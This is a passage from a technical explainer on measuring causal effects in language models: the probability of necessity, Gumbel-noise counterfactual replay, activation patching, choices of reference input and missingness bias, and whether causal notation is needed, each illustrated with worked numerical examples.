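No entry can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The share of "London" answers that would have changed is $(0.8 - a)/0.8$, which is between 62.5 and 87.5 percent. Using a fresh rerun assumes that the draws with and without the document are independent, which gives $a = 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and a share of 70 percent.

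### The probability of necessity

This share is what Pearl calls the probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive general bounds for it. If nothing confounds the cause and the outcome, and the outcome has probability $p$ with the cause and $p'$ without it, the bounds are

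$$\frac{\max(0,\; p - p')}{p} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1 - p')}{p}$$

There is no confounding here, because the experimenter decides whether the model gets the document. The bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can help narrow them. One assumption that determines $PN$ exactly is monotonicity, which here means that no output would name London only when the document is missing. $PN$ then equals the lower bound, $1 - p'/p$. American courts have often treated a doubled risk as enough for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a cautious standard if there is no confounding, since a doubled risk then means that $PN$ is at least one half.

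The bounds also help to interpret CoCo, which is the difference between two probabilities and the numerator of the lower bound. The score of 0.025 for "American" in the Tiger Woods summary could be a fall from 0.600 to 0.575 or from 0.030 to 0.005. If a model had sampled the word with the first pair of probabilities, the probability that the hidden text was necessary for it would be between 4 and 71 percent. With the second pair, it would be between 83 and 100 percent. Two words with the same CoCo score can therefore differ greatly in how likely they would have been to disappear without the hidden text.

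For whole texts, the answer depends on what counts as the same output. If removing the document lowers the log probability of an exact summary by 5, then $PN$ is at least $1 - e^{-5}$, or 99.3 percent. This figure is much less significant than it sounds, because a summary with a few words replaced by synonyms counts as a different output. It's more useful to ask whether the output would still have named London. A researcher can estimate the probability of naming London with and without the document by running the model many times each way, then calculate the bounds on $PN$ without any noise model.

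### Why outputs cannot identify the noise

Each output comes from a run with the document or a run without it. A researcher can therefore estimate how often "London" occurs with the document (0.8) and without it (0.3), but no number of outputs will show how often the same draw would give "London" in both conditions. Every value of that probability, $a$, between 0.1 and 0.3 fits the data equally well.

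Different sampling programs can produce these different values. A simple sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and gives each answer an interval as long as its probability. If "London" always comes first, its interval shrinks from 0–0.8 to 0–0.3 when the document is removed, and 62.5 percent of the "London" answers change. If the program puts "London" first with the document and last without it, the intervals are 0–0.8 and 0.7–1, and 87.5 percent change. Someone with access to the program could find out which figure is correct. But the figure depends on both the weights and the program that draws the tokens, so two companies running identical weights could get different figures.

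With more than two options, the order matters even if it stays the same. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the observed outcome was 2. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number drawn was between 0.25 and 0.5, and after the intervention that range belongs to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, that range belongs to outcome 4. The change from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is odd, because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

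### The argument for Gumbel noise

Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such results. Let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the probabilities of the observed outcome before and after the intervention. Another outcome $j$ can replace it only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the table, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 can replace outcome 2. Gumbel noise satisfies the condition because, with the noise held fixed, a losing option can overtake the winner only if its score improves relative to the winner's. In this example, outcome 2 remains in 77 percent of cases and outcome 4 replaces it in the other 23 percent.

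When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so Gumbel noise gives exactly the lower bound in the London example. With a third answer, it can give slightly more. If removing the document raises Paris from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowers Rome from 0.1 to 0, then 63.9 percent of the "London" answers change.

Stability is a reasonable principle, but it is not a finding about language models. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Noise models other than Gumbel also satisfy it. Much software samples only from the most likely tokens, and with that restriction Gumbel noise may violate stability.

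The choice of noise model matters most for rare words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that inferring Gumbel noise from an observed token always raises that token's counterfactual probability. For "London", it rises from 0.3 in a fresh run to 0.375. Suppose a model wrote an unusual name whose probability was 0.001 both with and without the document. A fresh run would repeat the name once in a thousand times, whereas Gumbel noise keeps it at least half the time, however much the other probabilities change. Tian and Pearl's bounds for this name run from 0 to 1, so the noise model alone determines the answer. This is a serious limitation because invented names in a summary are often improbable words.

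### What replaying the noise adds

The noise model affects which individual cases change, but not the averages. Without the document, 30 percent of all outputs would name London, whatever the value of $a$. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that averaging the counterfactual outcomes over all observed cases gives the same result as an ordinary intervention.

Their experiment shows how this can still be useful. They trained a treatment policy on records of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, and it was worse than the policy the simulated doctors had followed. Replaying the patients' histories with inferred noise made the new policy look about as good as an ordinary simulation did, so the average was just as misleading. However, the replays identified the 10 percent of patients who had died but who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One of these histories revealed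 that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model contained no information about blood sugar.

Chatzi and colleagues tested replayed noise on text from Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B. They generated answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one randomly chosen token in either the first or second half of each answer, and let the model rewrite everything after it. For both models, the new text was closer to the original with the old noise than with fresh noise. This result is expected from stability, so it confirms that the method works as designed but not that Gumbel noise is the right choice.

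In one of their stories, Captain Lyra finds a magical island, loses its treasure and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the same noise, the next sentence stayed the same. The wording then began to differ, and Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. The name evidently changed the model's probabilities enough to change the ending. This doesn't show that the model associates Maeve with happy endings, because changing one word early in a story changes the input for every later word. The noise is also tied to positions in the text. If the new version is one word longer, noise that favored a certain word at position 40 still favors it there, even if the word no longer fits.

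In another test, the models invented census records, and Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex. In Llama's records, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men, even though men and women had the same median income. The researchers measured a direct effect by keeping all the other attributes before income fixed, and a total effect by letting the model rewrite the attributes that came after sex. The total effect varied more from person to person. How many incomes stay the same depends partly on the noise model, since stability favors keeping the observed value.

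### Noise inferred from text that another writer produced

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) change the prompt, which is closer to removing a document. They want to show students improved versions of their own work. Their system infers the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's text, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates a new version with the inferred noise multiplied by a factor $\beta$.

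The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on students' summaries of short passages. Similarity is 1 minus the normalized edit distance from the student's text. Agreement measures whether the new text gets the score requested in the prompt, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training of the model | Similarity, no replay | Similarity, replay | Agreement, no replay | Agreement, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
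| No extra training | 0.314 | 0.560 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Student writing | 0.382 | 0.795 | 0.151 | −0.026 |
| Student writing and score comparisons | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

In the second row, replaying the noise made the new text very similar to the old one, but its score was no longer related to the prompt. Similarity between the two versions may therefore mean only that the noise was strong enough to reproduce the text, not that the changed part of the input was unimportant.

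The student's text didn't come from the model, so there was no true noise to recover. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge this and call Gumbel noise "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure". They suggest that a model without extra training assigns student writing a low probability, so the inferred noise mostly reflects the mismatch between the model and the writing. The same problem would arise if researchers used BART to infer the noise behind another system's summary.

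The method is also unsuitable for measuring a document's effect for two reasons. For summaries, $\beta$ was 0.1, and at that value the model no longer chooses tokens with its ordinary probabilities. The system also simplifies how it infers the noise. It draws the observed token's noise from all Gumbel values that lift the token above the highest logit, which is not the noise's distribution once the token is known. In the London example, even with $\beta = 1$, only 51 percent of the "London" answers would change, below the 62.5 percent minimum implied by the two probabilities.

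## The assumptions behind each measurement compared

All eight kinds of measurement compare a model's output under two conditions. They differ in what researchers change, what they keep the same and how they express the difference in output. Each kind depends most on a different assumption.

| Measurement | Change | Reference value | Held fixed | Outcome scale | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
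| CoCo | Passages of the document | Masked document | Scoring model, words of the summary | Difference of probabilities | Masking removes facts and adds nothing |
| Counterfactual VQA | Image, and with it the joint knowledge | The same constant for every answer | Question, weights | Difference of log scores | A uniform guess stands for the output without an image |
| Context-aware decoding | Passage | Prompt without the passage | Question, earlier words, weights | Difference of logits | The run without the passage shows prior knowledge alone |
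| Replaced names and added statements | A name, or the statement before a question | Original text, or an average over statements | Question, weights | Share of answers, or Kullback–Leibler divergence | The new text changes only the intended fact |
| Arithmetic word problems | Numbers or story | Original problem | Correct result, for the direct effect | Share of changed answers, or relative change in confidence | Calculation errors do not cause the changes |
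| Statistics of the training text | Nothing; researchers compare frequent and less frequent objects | Second most frequent object | Prompt, measured confounders | Percentage points | No unmeasured confounding |
| Authority swaps | One component of an activation | Its value under the paired prompt | Prompt, weights | Share of the gap in behavior | The edit triggers only computations that occur naturally |
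| Replayed noise | Document, or one word | Input without the document, or with another word | Weights, random draws | Change in one particular text | The noise model |

### Confounding

An experimenter who chooses the input rules out confounding by design. Xie and colleagues instead assume there is none. They leave the do-operator out of their formulas because nothing in their graph confounds the reported fact and the language prior. This assumption is doubtful, because reports of the same event may be in the training text. Such confounding doesn't distort a CoCo score, because the same model, with the same prior knowledge, scores both versions of the document. It would distort a comparison of models trained in different years, because the newer model is more likely to have seen reports of the event.

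The exception is the study of data statistics, because Elazar and colleagues took the training text as they found it.

Choosing the inputs also doesn't prevent confounding when researchers compare groups they form afterwards, such as the grounded and ungrounded answers in the Fakepedia study. The ungrounded answers may have concerned better-known facts, so a difference in activations between the groups could reflect how well known the facts were.

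### Running the same case twice

Pearl's natural direct effect depends on what would happen to the same patient both with and without treatment, so researchers can estimate it only by making an assumption they can't test. Díaz, Hejazi and colleagues (2020) study the interventional effect, an alternative that avoids this assumption, in *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders*.

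Instead of the amount of aspirin that this patient would take untreated, each patient gets an amount drawn at random from those that similar patients would take untreated. With $G_{x^*}$ for the random draw, the direct effect is

$$E(Y_{x,\,G_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*,\,G_{x^*}})$$

In the invented population where aspirin helps half of the treated patients and harms the other half, this effect is 1/2. A trial can measure it, but it is a different quantity from the natural direct effect. The interventional direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the ordinary total effect.

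A researcher can measure the natural effect itself in a frozen language model by activation patching. Copying the mediator's value from the run on the reference input $x^*$ into the run on the actual input $x$ gives the output $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ for that one case.

This also solves the blood-pressure problem, in which the treatment changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Díaz and colleagues expect such variables to be common in practice. A neural network has them throughout, because each early layer influences both the activation under study and, by other routes, the output. With two runs, the early layer influences the mediator through its reference value from the first run and the output through its actual value from the second.

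Researchers can even isolate a single path through the network. Suppose the input $X$ affects an attention head $Z$, both of them affect a later head $W$, and $Z$ and $W$ affect the output $Y$. Leaving out the noise terms, the effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ alone is

$$f_Y\big(z^*,\, f_W(f_Z(x),\, x^*)\big) - Y_{x^*}, \qquad z^* = f_Z(x^*)$$

Here $Z$ must take two values at once, its actual value when computing $W$ and its reference value when computing $Y$. Pearl notes that this effect isn't identified for patients even if all the noise terms are independent. For a network, each $f$ is code that accepts any arguments, so anyone with the weights can calculate the effect.

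All this works only if the researcher can set the mediator, and nobody can set the correct sum in the arithmetic problems. Companies that offer a model only through an interface usually let outsiders edit text but not activations. And if the model samples its words, an exact rerun requires the original random draws, so the researcher again has to choose a noise model.

### Can anyone remove prior knowledge?

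For an input, "without" has at least a few plausible meanings, such as an empty page or a different article. For prior knowledge it is harder to find even one. A trained model has no setting in which its weights work normally but contain no knowledge. The studies so far suggest four substitutes:

| Intervention | What it removes | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All stored facts | Grammar and the ability to use a document |
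| Training without certain texts | Facts found only in those texts | How the model uses documents |
| Invented names in the input | The connection between the names and stored facts | The difficulty of the text |
| Setting an activation to favor the context | Some of the influence of stored facts | Other computations that depend on the activation |

These would give different outputs, so "the output without prior knowledge" is undefined until someone chooses one. Narrower effects, such as that of training on one invented biography, are easier to define.

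Most of the eight measurements avoid the problem by changing the input and treating what remains as the contribution of the prior. But the effect of the input also depends on the weights, as the two orders of subtraction for CoCo showed. What remains also depends on the rest of the prompt and on what replaced the input, so it isn't purely prior knowledge.

### Reference inputs unlike anything in training

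A reference input can be unlike anything in training, as the empty document was for BART. It can also reveal part of the answer, like the noisy pictures in visual contrastive decoding, or contain facts of its own, like a replacement article. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score the importance of each part of an input, notes that the reference defines what counts as the "absence" of a feature. Black pixels are a common reference for images, but a model can respond to them too.

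Research on this problem mostly concerns such importance scores, but they are calculated in the same way, by removing something and measuring how the output changes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. The language model BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and each word's importance is then measured by replacing it with a mask token. The mask token did not appear in this training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and the random seed. Suppose two such classifiers give "wonderful" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.2. The word's importance is then 0.4 in the first and 0.7 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

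Hase and colleagues concede that, for one trained model, the experimenter's replacement of the word clearly caused the drop. They object to the interpretation, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and here it partly reflects chance. The objection is stronger when researchers call the output under the reference input "prior knowledge", because they are then explicitly attributing that output to training.

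One comparison of ways to remove text measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa classifiers lost when 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens were hidden. Accuracy fell least when attention to the tokens was blocked or the tokens were replaced with the mask token. Setting the tokens' embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token, and deleting the tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words seems the most principled method, but it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best one, possibly because a model that fills in most of a sentence adds content of its own.

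The most effective remedy was to add copies of the training examples with most of their tokens removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by as much as 22.9 points, nearly eliminated the differences between methods, and lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It is a good solution for someone about to train a model, but it is less useful for measuring an existing one because retraining may change how much the model relies on its prior knowledge.

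### Unfamiliar inputs and real priors

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that incomplete inputs push predictions in a consistent direction. One image classifier correctly detected a brain tumor, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumor visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on incomplete inputs $x'$ and on complete inputs $x$:

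$$D_{KL}\big(E[\text{Class}(f(x'))] \;\big\|\; E[\text{Class}(f(x))]\big)$$

Class$(f(x))$ marks the class that the model $f$ predicts for $x$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The measure can be positive even when the classifier behaves sensibly. Suppose 60 percent of scans show a tumor and a classifier is perfect on complete scans. If someone hides the whole scan, the best guess is always "tumor". The predictions shift from 60 to 100 percent "tumor", and the measure equals $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$. Researchers look for this kind of shift toward a default answer when they measure prior knowledge. The earlier tumor example is better evidence of an artifact, because the information needed for the right answer was still there.

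Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adding a linear layer, $R(z) = Wz + b$, to the model's final scores $z$. They train it to turn the scores for an incomplete input into the prediction for the complete one. This often worked at least as well as retraining the model, including in tests of Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. However, the correction makes the output without the input resemble the output with it, so it may also shrink the effect a researcher wants to measure. It would also be hard to apply to text generation, because $W$ would have about ten billion parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues recommend simpler versions when there are many classes.

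They also found that built-in support for missing data doesn't guarantee neutrality. XGBoost, a method for classifying tabular data, can process missing values directly, but using this feature seemed to worsen the bias on two datasets. Likewise, vision-language models that can run on text alone aren't necessarily neutral when the image is missing.

### Several references instead of one

Different references can give different but correct importance scores, even when the model handles every input perfectly, including unfamiliar ones. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models the best importance score depends on the reference. For example, a model might add up two features with weights 4 and 1, where the features have the values 0.1 and 1. Setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 0.4 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second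 seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead raises the output by an average of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first seems more important.

For image classifiers, Picard and colleagues wanted a reference that removes information but that the model still processes like natural images. None of the existing references they tested did both. Classifiers also made confident predictions from most images containing only the reference pattern, so the patterns carried information of their own. Picard and colleagues therefore generate an image for each model that leaves the model's second-to-last layer inactive. This improved the trade-off between the two goals, but models are harder to compare because each has a different reference.

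A common remedy is to average over many references drawn from real data $D$:

$$\Delta = Y_x - E_{x^* \sim D}[Y_{x^*}]$$

Averaging over replacements reduces the influence of any one odd replacement, but it also compares the document with a typical one instead of with no document. An effect that all documents share therefore disappears, as it does in the susceptibility score. The average can also hide differences between replacements. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.80 with the document, 0.02 with an empty page, 0.30 with the relevant sentence masked and 0.10 with a random article. The effects are 0.78, 0.50 and 0.70, with an average of 0.66. Reporting all three lets a reader see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of replacement.

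Editing activations raises the same problem inside the network, because later layers may receive values that no text would produce. Grant and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on the claim. If an unnatural change $v$ to an activation $h$ satisfies $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so the layer's output stays the same. The change is harmless for a claim about the whole layer, but not for one about its individual weights.

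Liu and Chen therefore check what happens after the edit. They force each later neuron to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

$$HPC = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(L)\,(L - L_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}\,|L_{\text{ordinary}}|}$$

$L$ is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers after the edit, and $L_\Pi$ is the same difference with the neurons restricted. If the edit gives 3, the restriction reduces it to 0.5, and a typical ordinary value is 5, the score is $(3 - 0.5)/5 = 0.5$. Among edits that changed the answer, this test identified those that worked through a planted pathway with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.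 Researchers could try the same test on a masked document, though Liu and Chen tested only edits to activations.

### An arrow missing from the graph

An arrow in a causal graph allows for an effect but doesn't require one. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim because it rules the effect out. The size of the error from wrongly omitting an arrow depends on what the researchers calculate.

A path missing from the graph does no harm if researchers set the input and record only the output, because the difference $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$ includes every path between them. It can cause errors when researchers divide that difference into direct and indirect effects. Suppose an input raises a logit by 1 directly, by 2 through an attention head and by 3 through an MLP, with no interaction. The total effect is 6. Researchers whose graph omits the MLP would hold the attention head fixed, measure 4 and call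 it the direct effect. That is the correct total for all paths that bypass the attention head, but 3 of the 4 comes through the MLP and is therefore indirect. The arithmetic experiment has the same problem, since its graph has no variable for the difficulty of the sum and the influence of difficulty is counted in the "direct effect" of the numbers.

With observational data, a missing common cause changes the estimate of the total effect as well. Suppose a model names the most frequent object 18 points more often than the second most frequent, and 10 of those points arise because the first object is more common throughout the training text. Then only 8 points come from its appearing together with the subject. A graph that omits overall frequency attributes all 18 points to the pairing, and more data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

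High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a causal graph is right, because two different graphs can lead to the same calculation and so to the same accuracy. The graphs in Counterfactual VQA and Possible Worlds VQA may be an example.

### One prompt, several effects

Most of the formulas treat the output as a single variable, such as one token's probability or the whole distribution of answers. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, instead define effects on events. An event here is a set of possible outputs with something in common, such as all texts about politics. Let $K(p, A)$ be the probability that a model with frozen weights produces a text in $A$ when given the prompt $p$. Averaging over the prompts that people normally use gives

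$$P(A) = \sum_p P(p)\,K(p, A)$$

The prompt has an "active effect" on the event if $K(p, A)$ differs from $P(A)$. The comparison is with normal use, so there is no control prompt.

Their example is a prompt that asks for a text in a politically progressive tone. It makes a progressive text far more likely but hardly affects the probability of a conservative one, which was tiny to begin with because few prompts concern politics. Among prompts that ask for political texts, however, conservative texts are fairly common, and the same prompt makes them much rarer. Here is the example with some invented probabilities, where 2 percent of prompts are political:

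| Event | All prompts | Political prompts | This prompt | Change from all prompts | Change from political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive text | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.95 | +0.944 | +0.65 |
| Conservative text | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.001 | −0.005 | −0.299 |

The fall in probability from 0.006 to 0.001 is negligible as a difference but sixfold as a ratio, so the description "hardly affects" also depends on whether the change is measured as a difference or a ratio.

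Similarly, an article may determine which politician a summary names but have almost no effect on whether the summary is in grammatical English. A single percentage for how much the summary relies on the article would mix these effects, and the mixture would depend on which events a researcher chose to count.

Park and Zhou also define a dormant effect, in which setting a variable alone doesn't change an event's probability, but setting it under some other intervention does. A passage that repeats a fact the model learned in training fits this definition. Adding the passage may not change the answer, but it would if the model had been trained without the fact. Expressing this in their framework would require including the training text as a variable, which their language-model example doesn't do.

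### Is the causal notation necessary?

The best argument for the notation is that it makes researchers specify choices that a phrase like "removing the language prior" leaves vague. To write $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$, they must decide what $x^*$ is, and to write a natural direct effect, they must name the mediator and the value it keeps. For example, Niu and colleagues expressed RUBi as a natural indirect effect, which led them to a version that uses the total indirect effect. That version was more accurate on VQA-CP v2 and added only one learned parameter.

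The objection to causal notation is that some papers use it for a subtraction they could have justified in a sentence. CoCo's derivation introduces a summarizer without prior knowledge and cancels it two lines later. Shi and colleagues arrived at a similar comparison for context-aware decoding without a causal graph, and RUBi was developed without one. The notation also doesn't determine the most important choices, including the constant that replaces a missing image and the strength of the correction. It can make a choice look more settled than it is, as when a paper uses "total effect" for a quantity that doesn't fit Pearl's definition.

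One way to judge a measurement is to ask whether a different graph would have changed the number. For CoCo and context-aware decoding, it mostly wouldn't have, because the researchers set the input and compare two runs. A different graph would change the data statistics, because the graph determines which variables to adjust for. It would also change the results for the automata, where selecting a corpus and imposing one gave opposite trends.
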